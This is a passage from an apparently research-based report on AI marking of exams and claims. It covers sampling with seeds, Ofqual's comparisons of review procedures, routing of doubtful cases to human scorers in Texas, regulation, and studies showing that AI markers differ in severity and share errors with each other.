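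Seeding an AI marker takes far fewer extra readings than seeding human markers. A board with 1,000 human markers needs 24 seeds for each of them, or 24,000 extra readings, while a single AI system that marks everything needs only 24 in total. Those 24 are enough only if the system is equally harsh on every kind of script. If it might treat short answers or second-language writers differently, each group needs its own 24. The board also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and keep the seeds out of the system's training data.

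Yes-or-no decisions need larger samples, because checking each one shows only whether the system was right. If an insurer's staff re-read 300 randomly chosen claims and find no mistakes, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If they re-read only 60 and find no mistakes, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below 5 per cent.

### Ofqual's comparison of four reviews

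Reviews after results come out can catch blunders that sampling misses, provided somebody complains. Before 2016 the reviewer saw the original marks and comments and was supposed to change a mark only if it could not be justified. Critics said that reviewers rubber-stamped the first mark, and also that they made too many small changes. More than 80 per cent of the mark changes in 2014 were within the original marking tolerance. Some teachers called requesting a review for a candidate just below a grade boundary a "one way bet", because the grade might well go up and was very unlikely to go down.

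Ofqual compared four procedures in 2015:

- In a review, the examiner saw the original marks and comments and followed the existing instructions.
- In a review with a tolerance, the examiner did the same, but the researchers kept the original mark if the new one was within 2 marks of it, or in another version within 3.
- In a single clean re-mark, one examiner marked a copy without the original marks and comments.
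- In a double clean re-mark with resolution, two examiners marked clean copies separately and then agreed a mark by phone wherever they differed.

The study used 280 scripts from three exam papers, each set by a different board. One paper had mostly short answers, one had longer answers marked by levels, and one had a mixture. All the scripts had been through a real review in 2014, and the researchers chose them to resemble the other reviewed scripts from the same paper. The 32 examiners were all senior and had reviewed scripts from the same paper that year. Each had to pass a marking test on five scripts before starting. They did the two kinds of review before marking the clean copies.

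The true mark was the average of all the clean marks on a script, about eight on two of the papers and twelve on the third. By this standard, 18 per cent of the original marks were exactly right and 74 per cent were within 2 marks. All four procedures did better. The double clean re-mark was the most accurate, with 28 per cent exactly right and 86 per cent within 2 marks. The ordinary review was next, about 5 to 6 percentage points behind. The single clean re-mark and the review with a tolerance were less accurate than the ordinary review and similar to each other.

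The procedures also differed greatly in how often they left a mark alone.

| Procedure | Mixed paper, unchanged | Short answers, unchanged | Longer answers, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review in 2014 | 36% | 43% | 26% |
| Review | 25% | 31% | 21% |
| Review, tolerance of 2 | 74% | 91% | 73% |
| Review, tolerance of 3 | 87% | 95% | 84% |
| Single clean re-mark | 14% | 23% | 12% |
| Double clean re-mark | 16% | 25% | 15% |

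The true mark for each script was the average of eight marks, which favoured the clean re-marks because they were included in that average. If markers' errors were unrelated, a clean mark would look about 12 per cent closer to the average than an equally accurate mark from outside it. The ordinary review still came closer to the average than the single clean re-mark, so that result is fairly safe. The lead of the double clean re-mark is less certain, because both of its marks were part of the average.

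The single clean re-mark did worse than the other methods on the paper with longer answers. It replaces one person's opinion of an essay with another's, whereas a reviewer who sees the original mark in effect averages the two.

The tolerance made the results less accurate, and a tolerance of 3 was worse than one of 2. It was meant to stop reviewers from replacing one legitimate mark with another, but it also cancelled small changes that were, on average, improvements. On the mixed paper, a tolerance of 2 cancelled them on more than half of the scripts. Ofqual concluded that no fixed number could separate errors from differences of opinion and that this required an examiner's judgement.

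Reviewers may also treat candidates more kindly when the result counts. On the mixed paper, real reviews lowered 23 per cent of marks, while the same kind of review in the study lowered 38 per cent. Ofqual suggested that examiners in real reviews may hesitate to take marks from someone who has asked for help, though marking on paper months later could also have made the study's examiners stricter.

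The examiners rated the double clean re-mark the fairest and most accurate, but the phone discussions took about six minutes a script. Of the 31 who answered a questionnaire, 14 preferred the existing review and none chose the single clean re-mark. They disagreed about what a review was, with 12 saying they in effect marked everything again and 12 saying they did not.

### The errors-only rule

Since summer 2016, reviewers in England have been allowed to change a mark only to correct an error. These errors are administrative mistakes such as a wrong total, failures to apply the mark scheme, and academic judgements that no reasonable examiner would make. A reviewer who would have given an essay 15 must leave a mark of 14 unchanged if it is defensible.

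Ofqual then checked whether reviewers followed the rule. For *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, Howard and Black (2017) took 175 reviewed scripts from nine papers in GCSE mathematics, AS-level biology and GCSE English literature. For nearly every paper, they recruited two of the board's reviewers and paired each with an independent subject expert. The expert's job was to ask why a mark should change and whether the original was plausible. The two pairs worked separately, then met to agree on the mark a correct review would have given.

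| Outcome of the real review | Share of scripts |
|---|---|
| Same mark as the panel | 28% |
| Reviewer and panel both changed the mark, but to different marks | 38% |
| Reviewer changed a mark that the panel found correct | 20% |
| Reviewer missed an error | 2% |
| Panel could not agree | 12% |

The real reviewers and the panel gave the same mark to 33 of 60 mathematics scripts, but to only 12 of 80 English literature scripts. Nearly all the scripts the panel could not agree on were in English literature. Examiners in that subject often differed over answers that mixed good material with irrelevant or wrong material, because some ignored the irrelevant or wrong parts while others counted them against the whole answer.

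Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017), published the same day, gives a more favourable summary, saying that examiners followed the rules in "a clear majority of cases". The figure is about two thirds if one includes scripts on which the reviewer rightly saw an error but chose a different new mark. That difference in marks would matter to a candidate near a grade boundary. However, the researchers deliberately chose few scripts with unchanged marks, whereas in 2016 reviewers left the mark alone in more than half of all cases. The 20 per cent therefore overstates how often reviewers changed marks without good reason.

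Howard and Black also surveyed about 1,250 marking reviewers, of whom only 64 per cent had received any training for reviews. Most understood the principle, but about half would give a candidate the benefit of the doubt when the original examiner had not, which is a change of opinion rather than a correction. The share of challenged grades that changed fell only from 19 per cent in 2015 to 18 per cent in 2016.

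The errors-only rule is fair to candidates who do not ask for a review, but it cannot correct marking that is consistently too severe. If an AI marker gave every essay two marks too few, most of its marks would still be individually defensible, and reviewers would rightly leave them alone. Only seeds or a blind sample would reveal the pattern. A low rate of successful appeals therefore does not prove that an organisation's AI is accurate, because reviews leave this kind of error uncorrected.

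### An AI marks everything and people set the scale

*Double Marker*, by the British company No More Marking, describes a system that uses teachers' marks to correct an AI that marks too harshly or too generously. The system is for mock GCSEs in English, the practice exams that schools set before the real ones. The AI compares all the pupils' scripts with each other, a method called comparative judgement, to produce a rank order and a relative scale. Teachers then mark a selected sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's results. Each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts instead of a whole class set. A program fits the AI's scale to the teachers' marks.

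The company also takes 20 per cent of the scripts from every school and has the AI judge them against each other, which puts all the schools on one scale. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, the system flags the script, and a senior marker can override the AI. Fourteen schools took part in a pilot in June and July 2026, and 50 signed up for the next round in the autumn. The company has not said how accurate the pilot's marks were.

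Despite the name, most pupils do not get double marking in the usual sense, because no teacher marks their whole script. The teachers' marks work more like seeds, except that people set the standard and the AI is adjusted to it.

The quality of that standard depends more on the number of teachers than on the number of scripts. Suppose ten teachers mark 65 scripts between them, their severity has a spread of 2 marks, and each teacher and the AI have an inconsistency of 3 marks. The whole scale will typically be off by 0.8 marks. Doubling the number of scripts per teacher reduces this only to 0.7, because the same ten people still set the standard. Adding ten more teachers with the same workload reduces it to 0.6, and pooling the marks from 14 such schools would reduce it to 0.2. This error moves every pupil's mark in the same direction, so it does not cancel out across a class the way marking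 errors on individual scripts do.

Setting the scale cannot improve the AI's rank order. If the AI overrates long, padded essays, as the invented markers A and B did, it will still place them above short good ones. A teacher's mark can reveal this, but only on the scripts that teachers mark. Double Marker also uses AI to transcribe the pupils' handwriting. If the AI misreads a page of a script outside the sample, the system will not flag it, because there is no teacher's mark to compare with the AI's.

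### Sending doubtful cases to people

In Texas's state school tests, known as STAAR, a computer program scores every written answer first, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least 25 per cent of the answers to human scorers. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the program learned from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. It estimated that scoring the redesigned tests entirely by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*).

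The 25 per cent includes two kinds of problem answer. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from the Texas education service centre ESC Region 13, says an answer triggers a "condition code" if it is blank, very short, mostly copied, off topic or in another language. The program also sends human scorers the answers for which it has low confidence in its score. These either fall between two scores or contain unfamiliar language, according to The Austin Chronicle. The human scores are also used to monitor the program during scoring.

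Routing of this kind reduces error only if the program's confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong. The best evidence from Texas is in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a report on the reading and writing tests. The program did poorly on the answers it had flagged as low confidence, which the agency took as a sign that the flag identifies answers that are hard to score. That is encouraging, but a useful flag must also leave few errors among the answers that the program scored with confidence, and this result doesn't show whether it does.

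Having people check only some cases can reduce or increase the total number of errors. Suppose a program scores 1,000 answers, gets 90 wrong and sends the 200 it is least confident about to people. If those 200 include half of the errors, they include 45. Because these answers are hard, people might get 30 of them wrong, which leaves 75 errors in total. If the confidence measure were no better than chance, the 200 would include only about 18 errors. People with an ordinary error rate of, say, 10 per cent would get 20 wrong, and the total would rise to 92.

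*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), an Ofqual working paper, warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems "do not necessarily reflect real-world accuracy". If confidence is measured by running the same model several times and seeing whether the marks vary, a model that gives padded essays too high a mark every time will get high confidence scores for those marks.

Industry figures seldom show whether checking only low-confidence cases works. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes an unnamed project whose marks agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91 per cent of tens of thousands of answers, and which sent low-confidence answers to people. It does not give the error rate for the high-confidence answers, which would show whether the routing worked. An organisation can find its own error rate by having people mark a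 random sample of high-confidence cases without seeing the AI's marks.

Requests for rescoring can't replace that sample, because schools ask about scores that seem too low, and some of those are low by bad luck. Dallas schools asked the state to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, but that alone doesn't show a serious fault in the program. In the real 2014 reviews of Ofqual's three papers, where people had done all the marking, between 40 and 55 per cent of the marks went up.

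### Whether routing is fair

Whether a person reads a student's essay depends on how the student writes. A former grader told The Austin Chronicle that a student with a flowery style would get a lower score than they deserved, and that one such case would be too many. The same objection applies to an insurer that lets an AI settle ordinary claims and gives unusual ones to staff.

Exam candidates have always had different markers, so being judged by a different reader is not in itself unfair. Fairness depends on whether two answers of the same quality can expect the same mark whichever route they take. Candidates get harsh or generous human markers more or less by chance, but routing depends on features of the writing. If people are more generous than the program, students with unfamiliar phrasing gain from being sent to a person, and conventional writers lose. If the program underrates an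 unusual style with high confidence, the students who use that style lose and no person sees their work.

A board can test for both problems by giving human scorers a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen answers, without telling them which are which. The average gap between the human and AI scores on the random answers shows how much higher or lower the program scores overall, which the board can correct by rescaling. If a gap remains for one kind of writing or one group of students after rescaling, the routing works differently for them, and the board has to send more of their work to people or improve the program.

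The Texas agency concluded that its design gave accurate, reliable and fair scores, and reported that every question met its performance criteria on a full random sample. But a good average across a random sample can hide a problem that affects a few students. If the program underrates 3 per cent of essays by a whole point because of their style, the average gap is only 0.03 points. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of these essays, which is enough to find the problem if somebody looks at them separately.

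### Who answers for the mark

Texas's arrangement would not be legal for GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual wrote to all exam organisations in September 2023 that an AI system may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, 2023). Ofqual (2024) reasoned that marking decisions require human judgement and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency in an AI's marks could be unfair to students. It saw more promise in AI that complements or checks human markers. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026 but said in its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

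The rule doesn't specify how much a person has to do, and Williamson treats this as an unresolved regulatory question. She lists possible models in which people second-mark every answer, second-mark some, or only monitor the statistics. She also points out that exam organisations must show that marking takes all the admissible evidence into account. If nobody can inspect how a system works, a board might not know whether the system had ignored the second half of an answer. Checking how it marks a few essays with altered second halves would at least expose the crudest failures of this kind.

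Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs on the House of Commons Education Committee in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they received a mark. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports his warning that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if an AI had been the primary marker. Explaining an AI's mark is harder than correcting it. Under the errors-only rule, a human reviewer can compare the script with the mark scheme and decide whether the mark is defensible without knowing how the AI reached it. But a student who asks for the reason behind the original mark may get a plausible explanation that does not describe what the system did.

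The Higher Education Act 2004 protects university marks from challenge by barring the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles students' complaints in England and Wales, from considering matters of academic judgement. Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students can therefore complain that nobody formed a view, although they cannot dispute the view itself. In a case that the adjudicator summarised in 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The adjudicator gave more weight to the marker's account of marking it than to an AI detection tool.

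That account becomes harder to give once AI is an official part of marking. A lecturer who approves 80 AI marks in an hour can hardly claim to have judged each essay. Dickinson's argument is a prediction about how complaints will go, not a ruling, but it gives universities a practical reason to record what the human marker did. A mark that the lecturer entered under a commit-first rule would be good evidence of independent judgement. A university that checks only a sample would have no such evidence for the essays that only the AI marked.

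The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate students' learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to override the results. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act does not fix how many scripts a person has to read, so a board could argue that a well-designed sample is enough. It also allows exceptions for some systems that only look for deviations in decisions people have already made, and its preamble gives the example of a tool that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern.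 An AI used only to check human marks may therefore face much lighter duties than one whose marks count.

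## How far AI markers share errors with people and with each other

Whether an AI is worth adding as a second marker depends on how large its errors are and how closely they match the other marker's. Several large tests from 2026 give figures for both, which differ a great deal between kinds of work.

### Severity and inconsistency in AI markers

AI models differ in severity far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had up to 12 models from four companies mark 2,377 essays at least three times each. On 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on average, equivalent to nearly 9 marks on the 40-mark essay. The models' marks all correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal this gap. On American school essays, the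 gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 per cent.

Severity also changes when a company updates its model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions and found that severity shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points. Re-marking the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Rescaling with 30 to 100 human-marked essays was enough to remove most of the error that rescaling can correct.

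The wording of the instructions also affects how accurately AI graders mark. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested AI graders on a computer vision exam that 570 students took. When they added a short instruction to be harsh and never give partial credit for code that did not run, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks out of 35. Of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 14 became badly inaccurate, and three of these gave almost every student zero. On a machine learning exam from another course, the same instruction made seven of the 17 models more accurate, because they had been too generous without it.

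AI and human marks can differ even with a detailed mark scheme. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten university exams, using three structured rubrics. The agent's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.97 but differed from them by 0.68 marks on average. A board also cannot assume that AI markers are always harsh or always lenient. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed models and people on one severity scale for rating hate speech. Every model was less severe than the median person, and models from the same company could differ widely.

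Rescaling cannot remove inconsistency, and most of the inconsistency in AI markers comes from a stable standard that differs from people's. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 934 psychology assignments from three English universities. After excluding 172 short pieces and one that a model failed to mark, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the remaining 761 out of 100. When they ran each model five times on 165 of the assignments, the degree class stayed the same for 87 to 99 per cent of them. But the models consistently overmarked weak work and undermarked strong work, giving on average 11.6 marks too many to work that people had marked below 50 and 11.9 too few to work that people had placed in the top class.

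Part of this pattern comes from the human marks. Each assignment had only one, and a mark of 85 is more likely to be too generous than too harsh, so even a perfect second marker would tend to give a lower one. The models' marks were also more tightly bunched than the human marks, with standard deviations 0.46 to 0.83 times as large. If 60 per cent of the variance in the human marks reflected real quality, the standard deviation of the true marks would be 0.77 times that of the human marks, so the ratios below 0.77 suggest that those models bunched their marks too tightly. Adding a constant to Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7, but stretching them to match the human spread raised it to 7.6, because stretching enlarged the errors as well.

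### Agreement with examiners on different kinds of work

The most favourable results for AI markers come from GCSE answers. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers, some handwritten, to 328 mock exam questions in five subjects. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. Each AI model then marked it, given the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction. The table gives the agreement between the best model in each subject and the examiners, measured by quadratic weighted kappa and averaged over the two examiners.

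| Subject | Best model | AI with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The lead in English is unlikely to be luck, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.14, but it comes from 899 answers to only eight questions. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers. They also chose the best of many models using the same answers on which they reported its result, which slightly inflates that result. Only two examiners marked each answer, too few to show how the AI would rank among examiners in general.

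The design of these comparisons can also favour the AI. On the computer vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that the best model, a version of Gemini, was 1.64 marks out of 35 away from the average of two human graders, while the two graders were 2.61 marks away from each other. But averaging two graders removes some of their error, so the average is easier to match than a single grader's mark. A third person as good as the other two would be about 2.26 marks from their average, so the model's real lead is smaller than it looks. The researchers allowed for this by testing their six best set-ups as if each were a third grader. Three did better than a human grader and three were level with one. Claude Opus 5 did significantly worse.

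A good result at one university does not necessarily carry over to another. In the psychology study, the best agreement between AI and human marks was a kappa of 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the prompt with each model, and no version was best for all models or all universities. Giving the models the full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini worse. The low figures may partly reflect inconsistent human marks, since older studies of psychology degrees in Britain found correlations between first and second markers as low as 0.47.

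The type of work matters even more than the place. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of physics work. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, the models' average mark correlated with the human marks at 0.85 without an official solution and 0.89 with one. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, so students' answers might be harder to mark.

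The results were different for essays. Five experienced markers each marked 55 scripts of five short essays out of 100, and barely agreed on which scripts were better. Two markers' rankings correlated at only 0.05, and their marks differed by 6.8 on average. Without marked examples, the five models gave an average mark of 52, compared with the markers' 66. With five marked examples, the models' average rose to 64, and the error of their combined mark, measured against the five markers' average, fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2.

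An error of 3.2 marks is less than half the difference between two human markers, but the models had not learned to recognise good essays, as their ranking of the scripts correlated with the human ranking at only 0.03. On these figures, a program that gave every script the same mark, the human average, would be only about 2.3 marks out, because averaging five markers who disagree at random produces very similar marks for every script. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the examples taught the models where marks usually fall. An exam board that checked only the average error would have accepted a marker that could barely rank the essays as people did.

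### Why closer agreement does not prove greater accuracy

An AI may agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are, or because it tracks the average of many people, including the mistakes they share.

Suppose again that true marks on the 40-mark essay have a standard deviation of 6 and each examiner's errors have a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that half of the error variance comes from tastes that all examiners share, such as a liking for long answers, so any two examiners' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table compares a second examiner with three invented AI markers.

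| Marker | Correlation with an examiner | Error spread |
|---|---|---|
| A second examiner | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| An AI that always gives the true mark | 0.89 | 0 |
| An AI with the examiners' shared tastes and no other error | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| An AI that exaggerates those tastes by half | 0.94 | 3.18 |

The perfect marker agrees with examiners the least of the four. It agrees with an examiner slightly less than a second examiner does, because it doesn't share their preference for long answers. The AI that exaggerates this preference agrees with examiners more than they agree with each other, although it is the least accurate marker in the table.

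In the psychology assignments, real models do seem to exaggerate in this way. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of the writing, including length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human and AI marks both rose with length and rich vocabulary. Together with the university, these features explained 11 per cent of the variation in human marks but between 32 and 37 per cent in each model's marks. Random error in the human marks explains some of the gap, but even if half of their variation were random, the features and university would explain only 22 per cent of the rest. Complex sentences raised the AI marks but had no detectable effect on the human marks.

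Agreement with the average can also hide a legitimate minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI models marked the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and models gave similar marks on ten of the answers. The other five concerned a company director's authority, and some reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, which the marking rules don't cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

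Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the majority's range, three fell in between, and one came close to the third examiner without consistently matching them. The sample is very small, and the majority may have read the law better, but 22 models repeating that reading do not count as 22 further opinions in its favour. An exam board with only AI markers would see near-unanimous marks and miss the sign that its rules needed rewriting. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing an AI marker makes this worse, because a model that marked like the third examiner would agree less with the human average and be rejected.

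People also cause some of the disagreements between AI and human judges. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that two people agree about 85 per cent of the time on which of two pieces of creative writing is better, and that No More Marking's AI agrees with people 82 to 83 per cent of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who head the company, read through the biggest disagreements and found that most came from people who had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. They sell the system, but such mistakes are familiar from ordinary marking. They also accept that close agreement between AI judges proves little, since an AI that only measured length would be highly consistent.

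### How often different models make the same mistakes

Running the same model again does not provide a second opinion. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs gave a highly repeatable mark, and that averaging more runs did not make it as accurate as a mark from a second trained person. Using another company's model seems better than rerunning the same one, but the two models often make the same mistakes.

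*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

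This makes a model a poor judge of similar models. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that AI judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A school could meet the same problem if its pupils write with the help of one model and its staff mark with another.

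Panels of AI judges contain far fewer opinions than members. The number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth is

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. This is the earlier formula for the variance of an average, turned upside down. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

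More recent models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adjusting for the difficulty of each case barely changed the result.

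Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in these tests. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent. As with human markers, a second marker that makes different errors helps only if it is accurate enough.

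AI models also make overlapping errors when they mark student work. In the psychology study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks did no better than the best single model at any of the universities. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least. In the physics study, all five models gave full marks to 13 wrong answers when they had no official solution. One of these answers was a plausible figure for the force on the bottom of a swimming pool that left out air pressure.

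### What shared errors do to the flag rate

An organisation with two AI markers will probably send a case to a person when the two marks differ by more than the tolerance. The gap between the marks has a spread of s√(2(1 − r)), where s is each marker's error spread and r is the correlation between the two markers' errors, so the spread shrinks as the errors become more alike. The table applies this formula to the 40-mark essay, with an error spread of 3 and a tolerance of 4.

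| Error correlation | Pairs flagged | Error spread of the average | Unflagged essays more than 4 marks out, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.12 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 28% | 2.37 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.60 | 101 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 2.81 | 145 |

When the markers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, people review about half as many pairs of marks as they would if the errors were unrelated, but they miss more than twice as many badly marked essays.

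The flag rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy on individual essays. If two models with an error correlation of 0.5 differ in severity by 4 marks, the tolerance flags 50 per cent of pairs instead of 18 per cent. A model update can cause a difference of that size, so the board should rescale both sets of marks before it interprets the flag rate.

For yes-or-no decisions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the equivalent formula. If two reviewers wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of invalid cases, the share that both wrongly accept is

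p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two AI reviewers each approve 10 per cent of invalid insurance claims and their errors are unrelated, both approve 1 per cent of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both approve 5.5 per cent. The share of invalid claims on which they disagree, and which would therefore go to a person, falls from 18 per cent to 9 per cent.

The formula also shows why a different supplier may help less than a more accurate model. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' own error rates mattered more than their family.

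### Measuring error correlation when the true mark is uncertain

Subtracting the same human mark from two AIs' marks and correlating the differences exaggerates how much error the AIs share, because the person's error enters both differences. On the 40-mark essay, if two AIs and one person have unrelated errors, each with a spread of 3 marks, the differences still correlate at 0.5.

Corsi and colleagues partly corrected for this problem by holding the human mark constant, which reduced the raw correlations between their models' errors from 0.90–0.93 to 0.74–0.78. Some distortion remains because, if the human mark is wrong, two accurate AIs will both differ from it in the direction of the true mark, and their agreement will look like shared error. Under the assumptions of the 40-mark essay, a figure of 0.76 would correspond to a real correlation of about 0.57, or less if the human marks were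 more erratic. The overlap is probably still large, but one human mark per script isn't enough to measure it.

Two blind human marks per script solve this problem. Call the AIs' marks A and B and the people's marks H₁ and H₂. Then

r = cov(A − H₁, B − H₂) / √(cov(A − H₁, A − H₂) × cov(B − H₁, B − H₂))

where cov is the covariance over all the scripts. Each covariance compares a gap from one person with a gap from the other, so the people's errors cancel out on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the AIs' errors. A constant difference in severity has no effect. With 200 randomly chosen scripts and the error spreads assumed here, an estimate near 0.5 will usually be within about 0.15 of the real figure. For yes-or-no judgements the standard may matter less. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately made up to 10 per cent of their reference answers wrong, the average correlation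 in a panel of ten open-weight judges moved only from 0.21 to 0.23.

This method cannot detect a bias that both people share with the AIs, such as the invented markers A and B's preference for length. Comparing marks alone cannot measure how far an AI shares errors with people, because a mistake that everyone makes looks the same as merit. Kohli found that panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel, but the study judged votes against the majority view of the same group of people, so any error most of them shared counted as correct.

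Comparing the marks with candidates' results in other exams, as the Cambridge researchers did with OCR's seed scripts, can reveal some of these errors. So can checking whether the markers contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues gave their models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and researchers can tell this without knowing which statement is true. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

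An exam board could do something similar with essays. It would take 100 scripts, add a paragraph to each that repeats earlier points in different words, and have both AIs mark the original and padded versions on separate occasions. If both give the padded versions higher marks on average, they share a bias towards length. The board would not need to know what mark any essay deserved, and it could have its human examiners mark the same scripts to find out whether they share the bias.

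## Giving every case an AI mark and a human mark

An organisation can also have one person and one AI mark every case blind, then combine the two marks into one. This needs one human mark per case, half as many as using two people. The benefit depends on the size and overlap of the two markers' errors, and on how the organisation combines the marks.

### Ways to combine the marks

The testing literature had a scheme for this long before current AI models existed. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, describe five uses of a marking program, from no role at all to marking alone. (David Williamson, the first author, is not the Joanna Williamson who wrote Ofqual's 2026 working paper.) In three of the five, every answer gets both a human and an automatic mark:

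- With the AI as a check marker, the person's mark stands unless the AI's differs from it by more than the tolerance. A second person then marks the answer, and only human marks count.
- With an equal average, the two marks have the same weight. A wide gap can again bring in a second person.
- With a weighted composite, the human mark becomes one more input to the program's formula, alongside features of the text such as grammar, and the formula sets the weights.

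Joanna Williamson points out that a board can also use gaps between the AI and human marks to check markers instead of scripts, and retrain those whose marks often differ from the AI's. In another design, the AI marks some of the skills in the mark scheme and a person marks the others. This split needs care, because a candidate may get credit twice for the same quality.

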